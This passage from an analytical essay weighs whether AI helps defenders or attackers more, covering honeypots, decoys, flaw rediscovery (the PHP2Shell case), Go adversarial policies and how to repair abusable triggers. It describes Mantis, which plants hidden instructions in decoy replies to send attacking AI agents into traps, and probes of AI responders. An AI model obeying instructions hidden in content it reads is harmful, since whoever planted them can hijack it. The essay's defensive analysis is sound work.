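The attacker can also study a product once and use what they learn against everyone who uses it. If the study takes S hours and each of n targets then takes t hours to attack, the attacker spends S/n + t hours per target. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey of the internet that recognized 7,605 honeypots from nine products by sending each a single packet. If learning to recognize them had taken 100 hours, that would have been about 47 seconds per honeypot. The survey also found that the owners of 27% of the honeypots hadn't updated them for 31 months.

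Commercial decoys have had the same problem. The company Thinkst offers decoy files and access keys that raise an alarm when someone uses them. Landsborough and colleagues describe research that found that Thinkst's fake cloud keys shared a run of characters, its programs carried the same certificate, and its documents came from one template and had the same file size. Because of these shared features, anyone who had examined a few of the decoys could recognize the rest.

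This evidence comes from decoys, but an attacker can study lockouts and filters in the same way. A purchased copy can't reveal how each owner has set up and uses the product. It may show that accounts lock after five failures by default, but not that one owner has changed the limit to eight, or which accounts that owner most needs to keep available. Owners who keep the defaults give up much of their advantage in knowledge.

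### When both sides run the same model

Suppose a company lets an AI model read its logs and block addresses, and an attacker downloads the same model. The attacker wants the company's model to block one of the company's customers. The model's decision depends on the logs, which the attacker can partly write, and on the company's private instructions. The attacker doesn't know whether those instructions list customers that the model must not block.

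The attacker can write both versions of the instructions and run each 1,000 times offline. Say the model blocks the customer in 90% of the runs without a list and in 5% of the runs with one. If the attacker thinks the two versions equally likely, the chance of success is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475.

Now the attacker becomes a customer and tries the same trick against their own address. If the company blocks that address, the probability that there is no list rises from 0.5 to about 0.95 (0.45 / 0.475), and the chance that the trick works on the intended victim rises to about 0.86. This one probe removes most of the protection the private instructions gave, and the attacker chose it before interacting with the company's system.

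The company can do better with the same model because it can run its actual instructions and learn that the trick works 90% of the time before anyone tries it. So the defender gains more from simulation, provided it runs one. The example also makes the attacker's task easy, since there is only one thing to find out. With ten independent yes-or-no settings, the attacker would have 1,024 versions of the instructions to simulate, and a real responder may also react to earlier log entries that the attacker can't see.

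The defender can simulate the attacker too, but it must first find out which model it is facing. *Say Shibboleth* describes decoy services that make an intruder name its model, write a short text or wait for a reply before receiving a promised credential. Pasquini and colleagues used the answers and writing style to pick the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. They also picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. When they told six models to give false names, the models' writing still helped to identify them. An attacker might avoid identification by using a model that isn't among the candidates.

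A defender who simulates an attacker using the same model can still mispredict its behavior if the instructions differ. Cordeiro and colleagues ran the same three models as attackers with two sets of instructions. The models recognized 19% of honeypots with ordinary instructions and 97% when the instructions explained the known signs of honeypots. A defender who simulated only the first set would have expected most of its decoys to work, when hardly any would have worked against attackers given the second. An attacker who guesses the defender's instructions can be just as wrong. Both sides therefore benefit from keeping their instructions private, but the attacker can probe at any time, while the defender has to wait for an attack.

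### Putting bait where the attacker's AI will look

If a defender can predict what an attacking AI will target, it can put a decoy there. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduces an early system of this kind, called Mantis. Mantis runs fake, easily breached services on the machine it protects. When an AI agent breaks into one, Mantis replies with text containing hidden instructions. These either send the agent into an endless tree of fake folders or trick it into giving the defender access to the attacker's machine.

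The designers tested Mantis against three attack agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time. The targets were three training machines rated very easy, which made the test harder for Mantis because an agent could quickly find the real weakness. Each setup ran ten times. Without Mantis, the agents broke in on 60% to 100% of attempts. With it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Mantis achieved its own aim in about 95% of runs.

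Mantis depends on models obeying instructions hidden in what they read, and developers have since trained models to resist this. Mantis's designers also conceded that attackers who knew about it could tell their agents to avoid its decoys or filter out its stock phrases. They expected such attackers to often need a person to guide the agent, which would make large-scale attacks more expensive.

Horizon3, which sells automated attack testing, published a test in June 2026 that used ordinary bait without hidden instructions. It summarized the results in a white paper for executives, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). The original study, *Honeyquest for LLMs* by Prinos, Brush and Denton, gave 21 models 174 questions. Each question showed something an intruder might see, such as a list of files or a web server's log, and the model marked the lines it would attack and the lines it took for traps. The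 models went for the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the 47 people who had answered the questionnaire in an earlier study, *Honeyquest* by Kahlhofer and Achleitner (2024).

The models often recognized traps, but when a model identified one in its reasoning, it still marked the trap for attack 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and fell for 68%.

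The white paper concludes that capable models are no better at resisting bait, but its own figures leave some doubt. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 took the bait 92%, 77% and 73% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 took it 82% and 72% of the time. Newer versions did better in both families, although that is only two families. The white paper also claims that every model did worse than the best human attackers, but the human figure of 37% is the group's average. Horizon3's web page claims only that every model exceeded the human baseline.

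A larger doubt is whether a questionnaire predicts a real attack. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered in a single turn from one fixed prompt, without tools or memory, and that the test covered only the stage at which an intruder looks around. The models also had less reason to be careful than a real intruder would, because nothing they marked on the questionnaire could get them thrown off a network.

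Taken at face value, the results show that decoys are good at detecting AI attackers but poor at distracting them. In Kahlhofer and Achleitner's study, people who saw decoys were about 22% less likely to find a real security risk. The models showed no such effect and identified 77.6% of the real risks, compared with 44% for the people. Ghifiardi's small test suggests that placement also matters. An AI agent that could reach a genuine leaked key ignored all the decoys placed beside it, though the test was run only once in each of two settings. When a fake key replaced the leaked one, an agent using a smaller model took the fake in 19 of 20 sessions. But removing the leaked key without adding a decoy also stopped every theft, so the fake key helped only with detection.

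### Attackers that recognize decoys

Antani, who promotes decoys, told the same briefing that a capable attacker may still recognize them. The jump from 19% to 97% in Cordeiro and colleagues' test is the best evidence for this. The signs of a honeypot appeared about equally often under both sets of instructions, but the models mostly needed an explanation before they treated those signs as evidence of deception. Their false-alarm rate on the one real service was only 0.7%. The models were openly available and, at 27 to 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on the researchers' own machines.

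The honeypots in the test were well-known products, and researchers had already published how to recognize them. A decoy that an owner designs from scratch should be harder to spot, but it won't be impossible. The models recognized about one honeypot in five without any help, for instance by noticing that a login accepted nonsensical passwords.

Horizon3's models attacked most of the traps they recognized, but recognition can still help an attacker, who doesn't have to leave the decision to the model. A few lines of ordinary code could remove every suspected decoy from the list of targets. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) argues that agents can also screen targets themselves, using signs of deception to decide whether to spend more of their limited budget on a machine.

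An attacker who recognizes a decoy can also use it as a trigger. In Ghifiardi's lab, anyone who used the planted key lost access for 15 minutes. In one run, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one without being tricked into it, and the service cut it off. An attacker who knew which key was fake could try to get a customer's agent to use it. Cordeiro and colleagues also found that an outsider could change what GasPot, a honeypot that imitates fuel-tank monitors, reported in later replies.

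Yet an attacker who knows that decoys exist may do worse than one who doesn't. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a study of 130 professional attack testers in which those who had heard that decoys might be present made less progress, even when they couldn't tell which systems were fake. According to hrbrmstr, the security company Tracebit found that warning AI attackers about decoys, including Claude Opus 4.7, sharply reduced their success. This conflicts with Horizon3's results, and nobody has yet established why. If Tracebit is right, an owner could safely announce that it uses decoys, as long as it doesn't reveal which systems are fake.

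### How much to keep secret

Cryptographers have settled a similar question. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle says that only the key should need to be secret. A design that many people use for years will eventually leak, but a user can replace a compromised key in moments.

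A lockout threshold works very poorly as a secret key. If sensible limits run from three to ten wrong passwords, there are only eight possible settings, and anyone with an account can find the right one in at most ten attempts. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one. An owner who discovers that an attacker knows the threshold can change it, but only to one of seven others.

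Which items are decoys can be a better secret. If an owner hides one real access key among 99 fakes, an intruder who picks at random has a 1% chance of getting the real one, even if they know how the scheme works. This works only if the fakes look exactly like the real key, and the characters shared by Thinkst's fake keys would have given them away. Landsborough and colleagues also suggest making real machines look like honeypots, so that an attacker who avoids anything suspicious would avoid the real machines too.

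The defender usually knows its own triggers better, especially where it has changed the defaults or where the damage from setting one off depends on its business. If the trigger is visible and the product is widely sold, an attacker may catch up after a few probes. Secrecy can delay attackers and force them into activity that the defender might detect, but an owner should choose its rules as if the attacker had already read them. The company with the AI responder would do better to add the list of customers that the model must not block than to rely on hiding its instructions. With the list added, the attacker's trick would work only 5% of the time, even if the attacker knew about the list.

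## Would the defender's own testing find what the attacker finds?

An owner can know every rule in its defenses and still overlook a way of abusing them. The optimists' second premise is that the owner's AI will find the abuse by testing before an attacker does. That depends on how many weaknesses exist, how hard each one is to find, and how similar the owner's search is to the attacker's. The evidence comes from software flaws and the game of Go, and none of it measures triggers.

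### A small attacker against a large defender

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson argued that testing can't protect a large system. He supposed that Windows 2000 had 1,000,000 bugs and that a tester would run into each one once in 1,000,000,000 hours on average. According to the essay, an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug in that year. A defender with the source code and 10,000,000 hours of testing finds 100,000 bugs in the same year, but has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug.

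Those figures don't follow from the essay's own assumptions:

- With a million bugs, a tester finds 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.001 bugs an hour.
- Paddy's 1,000 hours yield one bug, as the essay says.
- Brian's 10,000,000 hours yield about 10,000 bugs, which is 1% of the million.

So the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is about 1%. The printed figures would be right if Brian had 100,000,000 hours. Anderson also writes that Brian will have found the bug after ten years, but on these assumptions the chance would still be only about 10%. The correction strengthens Anderson's argument, since Brian's chance of having found the bug is a tenth of what the essay claims.

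Giving both sides the same resources makes things worse for Brian, the defender. If Paddy, the attacker, also had 10,000,000 hours of testing, he would find about 10,000 bugs, and Brian would have found only about 100 of them.

Anderson considered some ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. Even if only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy just needs 100 helpers. A single change may remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler eliminates a common kind of memory error. Mozilla made this sort of change when it froze the shared templates in Firefox. Designers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make applications harder to write.

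It is more realistic to treat triggers as a small critical part of the system. Anderson's argument requires "enough different security vulnerabilities to do statistics", but a login page has only a handful of lockout rules.

Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the conclusion people draw from such models, that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. He points out that a security team does more than find and fix bugs, and that this view makes anything short of perfection sound worthless. Brian could miss Paddy's bug and still notice when Paddy uses it, or limit what Paddy can reach from one computer.

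### Easy flaws and hard flaws

Anderson's example makes every bug equally hard to find. The model in another of his papers, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, lets the difficulty vary. If λ is the rate at which a searcher finds a particular flaw and T is the number of hours spent searching, the chance of having found that flaw is

1 − e^(−λT).

For Brian, λT is 10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.01, which gives about a 1% chance of finding the flaw. A flaw that takes ten hours to find on average has a 63% chance of being found within ten hours and an over 99.99% chance within 100. The defender's expected coverage is the average of these chances over all the flaws in a system.

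Coverage can be very low even when the defender's testing has helped a lot. Suppose a system has 10 easy flaws, each with λ = 0.1 per hour, and 990 hard ones, each with λ = 0.0001 per hour. In 100 hours of searching, the defender finds nearly all of the easy flaws but only about 1% of the hard ones. That is about 20 flaws out of 1,000, a coverage of 2%.

But an attacker is much more likely to find the easy flaws. On an unrepaired copy of the system, the easy flaws turn up at a combined rate of 10 × 0.1 = 1 an hour, and the hard ones at 990 × 0.0001 = 0.099 an hour. So the first flaw the attacker finds is an easy one about 91% of the time (1 / 1.099), and the defender has almost certainly found it already.

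Once the defender has fixed what it found, about 980 hard flaws remain, and the attacker finds them at a combined rate of about 0.098 an hour. The expected time to a first find rises from 0.9 hours to about ten. More testing gives these results:

| Defender's hours of search | Share of all flaws found | Chance that the defender has the attacker's first find from an unrepaired copy | Attacker's expected time to a first find after repairs |
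|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.9 hours |
| 100 | 2% | 91% | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 10% | 92% | 11 hours |
| 10,000 | 64% | 97% | 27 hours |

The first 100 hours of testing multiply the length of the attacker's search by about eleven, and the next 9,900 hours multiply it by less than three. The numbers are invented, but any system with a few easy flaws and many hard ones will behave similarly.

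How much this helps depends on who is attacking. A criminal working through thousands of websites may give up on one after an hour, so 100 hours of testing would stop most such attacks. But a government agency that wants to get into one particular system is willing to spend 27 hours. Gaynor makes a similar point about defenders who plan for amateurs and then face Russian military intelligence.

### When AI speeds up both searches

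Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* shows that, in an ideal case, the effects of a tool that helps attackers and defenders equally cancel out. The paper compares software whose source code anyone can read with software whose code is secret, but the algebra also applies to AI.

In a large system with flaws of many different difficulties, the rate at which testers find new flaws falls roughly as K/t, where t is the number of hours already spent finding and removing flaws and K depends on the code's initial quality. If each hour of testing had been ten times as effective from the beginning, for both attacker and defender, the attacker would find any remaining flaw ten times as fast, but the defender would already have removed more flaws. These effects cancel, so the attacker would take as long as before to find a flaw.

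But AI arrived after developers had already tested most of the software in use. Take a product that has had 10,000 hours of testing by older methods, and let K be 1, so that an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. Then both sides get an AI that makes every hour of searching worth ten of the old ones. If the defender tests with the AI for s hours and fixes what it finds, the attacker's expected time to a first find is

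(10,000 + 10s) / 10 hours.

On the day the AI arrives, that figure is 1,000 hours. It rises to 2,000 after the defender has tested with the AI for 1,000 hours, and returns to 10,000 only after 9,000 hours. So the defender has to test with the AI for nearly as long as it ever tested without it to get back to where it was, and any testing after that leaves it better off than before the AI arrived.

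This agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe's conclusion that the attacker gains first and the defender later, though it comes from a different model. The defender could get through the 9,000 hours of work in 45 hours by running 200 copies of the AI in parallel, if it can pay for the copies and repair flaws as fast as the copies find them.

### Why the same model makes the searches overlap

So far the two sides have searched independently, but similar tools tend to find the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe noted.

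Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 of them. If all the flaws are equally hard to find and the searches are independent, the two lists will share 10 × 10 / 100 = 1 flaw on average, leaving the attacker with nine that the defender missed. If both sides instead use a model that can recognize only 20 of the 100, the lists will share 10 × 10 / 20 = 5 flaws on average, leaving the attacker with only five. The model's limitations help the defender because they also stop the attacker from finding the other 80 flaws, until someone searches with a different model.

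Two searches with the same model can give different results because a language model's output varies from run to run. If one run has a 2% chance of finding a certain flaw, ten runs have an 18% chance and 100 runs have an 87% chance. A defender that stops after ten runs will usually miss the flaw, and an attacker might find it on the first run.

The instructions given to the model matter too. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to run code on WordPress sites without logging in. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* explains that the researchers adapted a prompt OpenAI had published for solving a math problem. They told the model to use at most four agents and to work for at least six hours. It produced a complete attack in just over ten hours, for about $25. The company's account, *Exploit brokers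 pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), contrasts that cost with the price such an attack can fetch.

Other people had the same model and could read the same source code, so the choice of prompt may have made the difference, but nobody has shown that a simpler prompt would have failed. Two other companies, Calif and Hacktron, reproduced the attack that weekend, according to Searchlight Cyber. But WordPress had already released the fix, which could have shown them where to look, so this doesn't count as rediscovery.

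A defender can vary its own prompts, even though it can't copy an attacker's private one. Anderson notes that software may seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, yet a second tester may quickly find several bugs. The same reasoning favors testing with a second model, or with very different instructions, over running the first search for longer. In the mixed example, a second searcher for which even 100 of the 990 hard flaws were easy to find would help far more than another 900 hours with the first.

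### Using overlap to estimate what is missing

Defenders can estimate what share of the flaws they have found from the overlap between two of their own searches. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. If one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The two searches have found 70 different flaws, so about 30 remain.

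The method works only if the searches are independent and all the flaws are about equally easy to find. In the mixed example, two separate 100-hour searches would each find about 20 flaws, and the 10 easy ones would be on both lists. The estimate would be 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 flaws, but the system has 1,000.

Two runs of the same model are likely to report the same flaws, because the same flaws are easy for both to find. A defender who keeps seeing the same flaws may conclude that its AI has found nearly everything, when many flaws that are harder for that model to find may remain.

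### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rediscovery measures this overlap in practice. If it is common, the defender's finds take a lot away from the attacker. In the early 2000s, Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tried to estimate how common it was. He assumed that any remaining flaw was equally likely to be the next one found, because different researchers look at different parts of a program. On that assumption, the chance p that someone else will find a newly discovered flaw during the software's life satisfies

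p ≤ flaws ever found / all flaws in the software.

Nobody knows the total number of flaws, so Rescorla planned to infer it from how quickly discoveries slow down. In the simplest model he describes, the discovery rate is N × b × e^(−bt), where N is the total number of flaws, b is a constant and t is time. The coverage formula gives the same rate if every flaw has the same λ. If discoveries don't slow down, the supply of flaws is effectively unlimited and rediscovery must be very rare. Rescorla couldn't rule that out from his data.

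There was also evidence that people often rediscover the easiest bugs. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time they were reported. But these were ordinary bugs that customers ran into while working, and Rescorla notes the common view that security flaws are harder to find.

Rescorla used p to ask when it makes sense to disclose a flaw. Disclosure leads to attacks on machines that still lack the fix, at a total cost C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, an attacker may find the flaw and exploit it secretly for a while, at a further cost C_priv, before it becomes public anyway. In his worst case, where only attackers rediscover flaws, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

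p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the two costs are equal, p has to be above 50%.

The calculation is much easier for the owner of a trigger. A company that changes a lockout rule on its own server doesn't have to tell anyone, so C_pub is close to zero and the condition holds even if rediscovery is unlikely. The company still has to weigh the drawbacks of the change itself.

Rescorla's estimate depends on researchers searching independently. If thousands of them now use the same few AI models, rediscovery could be more common than he estimated.

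### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. One flaw arose when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment: PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The other could leave PHP using memory it had already freed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026).

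Several teams found these flaws within weeks of each other. OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) gives the companies' own timelines. On July 30, OpenAI invited the security company Calif to join Patch the Planet, a program that gives people who look for flaws in open-source software access to its models. On August 1, Calif researcher Ryan Austin found several routes of attack, and Calif reported the first flaw on August 11. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the same flaw 18 days after Austin's first results, on August 19, and reported it on August 24.

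OpenAI's researchers were quicker than Wiz. They independently reported the same root cause on the same day as Calif, according to a PHP Foundation statement quoted in ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, adds that the security company Trail of Bits found the same flaws.

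The accounts differ on whether the discoveries were independent. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that OpenAI and Wiz later verified the flaws, which is a weaker claim than independent discovery. Tom's Hardware credits Wiz with an additional flaw, while MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that OpenAI said Wiz independently discovered both. The foundation's statement clearly supports rediscovery by OpenAI, but it describes Wiz's report as another way of attacking the same problem. The claim that Wiz found both flaws by itself therefore rests mainly on statements from Wiz and OpenAI.

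Even if all the discoveries were independent, a shared model may not be the reason for the overlap. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz used it too, along with its own tool and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and gave Google's model most of the credit. A 2024 audit had also found signs of the memory problem, so anyone who had heard about the audit would have known where to look, although PHP's developers knew of no way to run code with it.

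We also can't estimate the rate of rediscovery from this case. It attracted attention because the flaws were so serious, and serious flaws in a famous program are the ones several teams are most likely to pursue. An estimate would require a list of every flaw each team found in PHP, including those no other team found.

### Did attackers find the PHP flaws too?

Attackers had 71 days between Calif's first report and the release of the fix. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. That may well be right, but attacks began before the announcement. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon's monitoring system caught attempts to exploit the flaws before they became public, and that Amazon couldn't say how the attackers had learned of them. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Cloudflare,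 which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement.

Leaks are a likely explanation. The flaws' identification numbers began to circulate on October 20, and Calif mistakenly published a video showing its attack working. Attackers who had found the flaws themselves in August or September would have had little reason to wait until the last few hours. Still, a careful attacker might have used the flaws on a few valuable targets without anyone noticing.

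An attacker could have had the same tools. Austin said he used no special models and nothing that other people couldn't get, according to OKdiario. But he warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", and The Vanguard USA, citing *WIRED*, reports that Calif relied partly on human expertise. An attacker with GPT-5.6 Sol and less knowledge of PHP might have found nothing.

The search also didn't find all of PHP's flaws. On October 23, two days after the fixes came out, the PHP project published an advisory for a related flaw that affected even the fully patched versions. By then, several expert teams had spent weeks on the problem with some of the best models available.

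The security consultant Jake Williams told *WIRED* that more long-lived bugs would surface, but that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". That fits the mixed example, in which early searches soon use up the easy flaws. But a flaw that is hard for one model may be easy for the next. Researchers with AI turned the PHP flaws, which had survived for more than a decade, into working attacks in about two weeks.

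In the mixed example, if a new model made 100 of the hard flaws as easy to find as the first ten, the attacker's expected time to find a first flaw would drop from about ten hours to about six minutes. The defender would then have to search again before the attacker did.

### What self-play missed in Go

A defender could also let one copy of its AI attack another repeatedly, training its AI on each defeat. Programs that play the board game Go have trained this way for years. KataGo, one of the strongest, learned largely by playing against itself, so its opponent was always as good as it was.

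Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether such a program still had weaknesses by training other programs to beat KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the trick and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help.

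Self-play probably missed the weakness because a copy of KataGo rarely steers the game toward positions that KataGo misjudges. In the coverage formula, λ was very low for self-play and much higher for a search aimed at KataGo, so more self-play wouldn't have helped much. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the adversaries hadn't trained against, so testing KataGo against one of those might not have exposed the weakness either.

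This is a problem for the simplest version of the parity argument. The adversaries were much weaker than KataGo at Go overall, yet they found a weakness that an opponent as strong as KataGo had missed. An attacker who has trained a system against a particular defense could beat it in the same way, even if the defender's AI matches the attacker's in general ability.

Defenders could train such adversaries too, and find the weaknesses themselves. KataGo's developers had the program before anyone else and could have run this search first. But discovering the core weakness was not enough to remove it. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained to resist the attack.

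The experiment also made the adversaries' task easier by letting them practice against KataGo itself. An attacker without a copy of a company's defense can't practice against it unnoticed. And Go has far more possible positions than a typical lockout rule has settings.

### Searching for ways to abuse a trigger

The easy-and-hard distinction probably applies to triggers, although nobody seems to have measured it. Locking every account by entering five wrong passwords for each is an easy abuse that is listed in MITRE's public catalog. Almost any AI agent told to disrupt a login page would try it within minutes. Both an attacker and an owner testing its own login page will find it.

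Abuses that are harder to find may involve several systems or other people's behavior. For example, suppose a bank automatically freezes any account that receives money from an account on its fraud list. An attacker who controls a listed account could send one cent to a company's payroll account the day before payday, and the freeze would stop the company from paying its staff. The bank's AI would find this in testing only if the test included companies with payrolls and paydays, and if the AI's instructions counted a missed payday as damage. A more capable model would still miss the attack if the test left out either one.

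The bank does have one advantage over Brian, because it has a limited number of rules. Suppose it has 20 automatic rules and can provoke each in 30 different ways. At one test a second, it could try:

- every provocation of a single rule (600 tests) in ten minutes;
- every combination of provocations for two rules (171,000 tests) in about two days;
- every combination for three rules (about 31 million tests) in almost a year, or in under four days with 100 copies running at once.

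Exhaustive testing on this scale is impossible for a large program, and an attacker could hardly do it on the bank's live system without being noticed. The testing would let the bank find every abuse made up of three or fewer of the listed provocations, whatever model the attacker uses. It would miss any provocation that isn't among the 30 listed, so the bank's AI may be most useful for thinking of more to add.

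## Can a defender repair a trigger it knows can be abused?

Suppose the bank's AI finds in testing that sending a company one cent from an account on the fraud list will freeze its payroll. The bank now knows about the abuse before any attacker does. The optimists' third premise is that the bank can then repair the trigger.

Repair is a safer assumption for coding errors than for triggers. A coding error makes a program do something nobody wanted. PHP's developers never meant it to reuse memory it had already freed, so correcting that flaw took nothing away from anyone. The bank's freeze rule contains no such error. Thieves move stolen money through other people's accounts, and the bank wrote the rule to stop that money before it leaves. The attacker's cent did come from a listed account, so the rule worked as designed. An attacker can exploit the rule by producing the evidence it acts on,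 and any change that makes it ignore the attacker's cent may also make it ignore some thieves.

### When abuse pays

Abuse pays when the harm of the induced response, as the attacker values it, exceeds the cost of faking the evidence. An attempt can fail, so the condition is

p × q × V > c.

As before, p is the chance that the trigger fires, q is the chance that the response is the expected one, and c is the cost of trying. V is what the harm is worth to the attacker, which can differ a lot from its cost to the owner. A missed payday might cost the company $50,000. It is worth nothing to most people, perhaps $5,000 to a competitor who wants to hire the company's staff, and more to an extortionist who can threaten to cause one every month. The bank can't observe V, so it has to guess who would most like the company to miss a payday.

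The bank can raise c, lower p or q, or lower V by making the response less harmful, but each of these changes may make the rule less effective against thieves. If the freeze prevents $40,000 of theft a month and its abuse costs customers $10,000 a month, a repair that ends the abuse but lets through 10% of the prevented theft costs $4,000 a month and is worth making. If the repair lets through 30%, it costs $12,000 a month, and the bank would do better to leave the weakness in place.

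### What each repair costs

The simplest repair is to raise the threshold. The bank could freeze an account only when a listed account sends it at least $1,000. The attacker would then have to give the victim $1,000 to freeze its payroll, which would deter most people but not the competitor who values a missed payday at $5,000. But a thief could move $49,950 without a freeze by sending 50 transfers of $999. To deter the competitor as well, the bank would have to raise the threshold above $5,000, which would let thieves move even more.

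The bank could instead demand evidence that is harder to fake. In a February 2000 discussion of this repair on a firewall mailing list, a network administrator named Michael Rash proposed blocking an address only after an attack that needs two-way communication, so that forged addresses wouldn't work. To open a web connection, for example, a sender has to repeat a number that the receiver sends to the claimed address, and someone who has forged the address never sees the number.

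Robert Graham, chief technology officer of Network ICE, explained in *Automated IDS response* (2000) that the company's BlackICE firewall didn't block someone who merely probed a machine for Back Orifice, a program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer. An attacker could forge such a probe, and genuine ones were too common to be worth blocking, at about 20 a day for an average cable-modem user. The firewall began blocking only when the protected machine answered the probe. An outsider can't easily fake that answer, but by then the machine is probably already infected.

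Another user on the list wrote that BlackICE blocked only attacks that nobody could forge. But the public record of its forged-address flaw dates from 2003, so the products evidently still acted on some evidence that attackers could forge. Authentication also wouldn't help the bank, which already knows who sent the cent. The bank would need proof of what the recipient intends, which doesn't exist.

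If the bank requires a second, independent signal before it freezes an account, the attacker has to fake both. Suppose a real theft sets off each signal 90% of the time, and an attacker can fake the first 90% of the time but the second only 10%. Requiring both would catch 81% of thefts, and 9% of fakes would still cause a freeze. For the second signal, the bank might check whether the account sends money out soon after the suspicious transfer arrives, as a thief's helper would. But a payroll account sends out a lot of money on payday, so an attacker could still freeze it by sending it a cent. The bank would do better to check whether the outgoing amount roughly matches the incoming one, because the attacker could fake that only by sending the company an entire payroll. Either way, the bank has to wait for the second signal, and a thief who splits up the money may never set it off.

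Foo and colleagues describe systems that apply the same idea to whole machines. Several differently built copies of a service vote on each result, which hides the effect of an attack as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of them. AI reviewers could vote on alerts in the same way. If an attacker can fool each of three independent reviewers 20% of the time, they will fool a majority about 10% of the time. If the reviewers were three copies of one model, they would tend to fall for the same forgery, so the attacker would still fool a majority close to 20% of the time.

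The bank could also freeze only the money that came from the listed account. An attacker who sends one cent would then lock up only that cent, and V would fall to almost nothing. This is probably the bank's best option, but a thief's helper may also hold stolen money from accounts that nobody has listed yet, and the helper could now move that money out. Computer defenses have similar partial responses. According to Foo and colleagues, the intrusion detector Snort can overwrite the dangerous part of a packet and let the rest through, while another system can limit a user's resources or ask for a login. Making a response reversible helps only if the harm is reversible too. The bank can lift a freeze after an hour, but if the payroll deadline fell within that hour, the staff won't get paid on time.

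Finally, a person could confirm each response. Crumrine (2000), writing from a US State Department address, favored this approach in *Automated IDS response*, part of the same mailing-list discussion. He had stopped letting products change his settings automatically, and concluded, "Right now, I trust a human more than a brick." Human confirmation brings back the delay that automation was meant to remove, and it takes a lot of staff. If an operations center receives 17,000 alerts a week and spends five minutes checking each, that is about 1,417 hours of work, enough to occupy about 35 people full time.

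### Which repairs AI makes cheaper

AI helps most with confirmation, because a model can do it instead of a person. The guarded model that Koutidis and colleagues tested took about 14 seconds per call, so it could read a week's 17,000 alerts on one machine in under three days. But it missed 11 of 200 hostile prompts, and an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

AI can also gather a second signal quickly, for example by checking a company's payroll dates before the bank freezes its account. It can replay thousands of past transfers to find the least costly threshold, though thieves can still stay below it. It can help write narrower responses, such as holding one payment instead of freezing the whole account. It helps least with authentication, because senders all over the internet would have to change how they prove who they are.

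Even when AI makes a repair easier, somebody still has to check that it works. Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, argues that attackers benefit from AI first because a successful attack is easy to verify. Developers can therefore train a model on thousands of attempted attacks without a person grading them. Nobody has an equally easy test of whether a defense will hold, since a defense that nobody has broken may still be breakable. He expects more capable models to widen this gap about as often as they narrow it, and advises defenders to favor measures they can check, such as a patch that they can confirm closes a particular hole.

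Montenegro works for an advisory firm, the Futurum Group, and his argument doesn't rest on an experiment. He is half right about the bank. It can check in seconds that one cent no longer freezes a payroll. But it can't tell by replaying old thefts whether the new rule still stops thieves, because that depends on what thieves do next.

### Assuming that the attacker knows everything

An owner choosing a repair has to judge how much the attacker is likely to know. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) found that the worst-case assumption, that the attacker knows everything, can make an automated defender perform worse.

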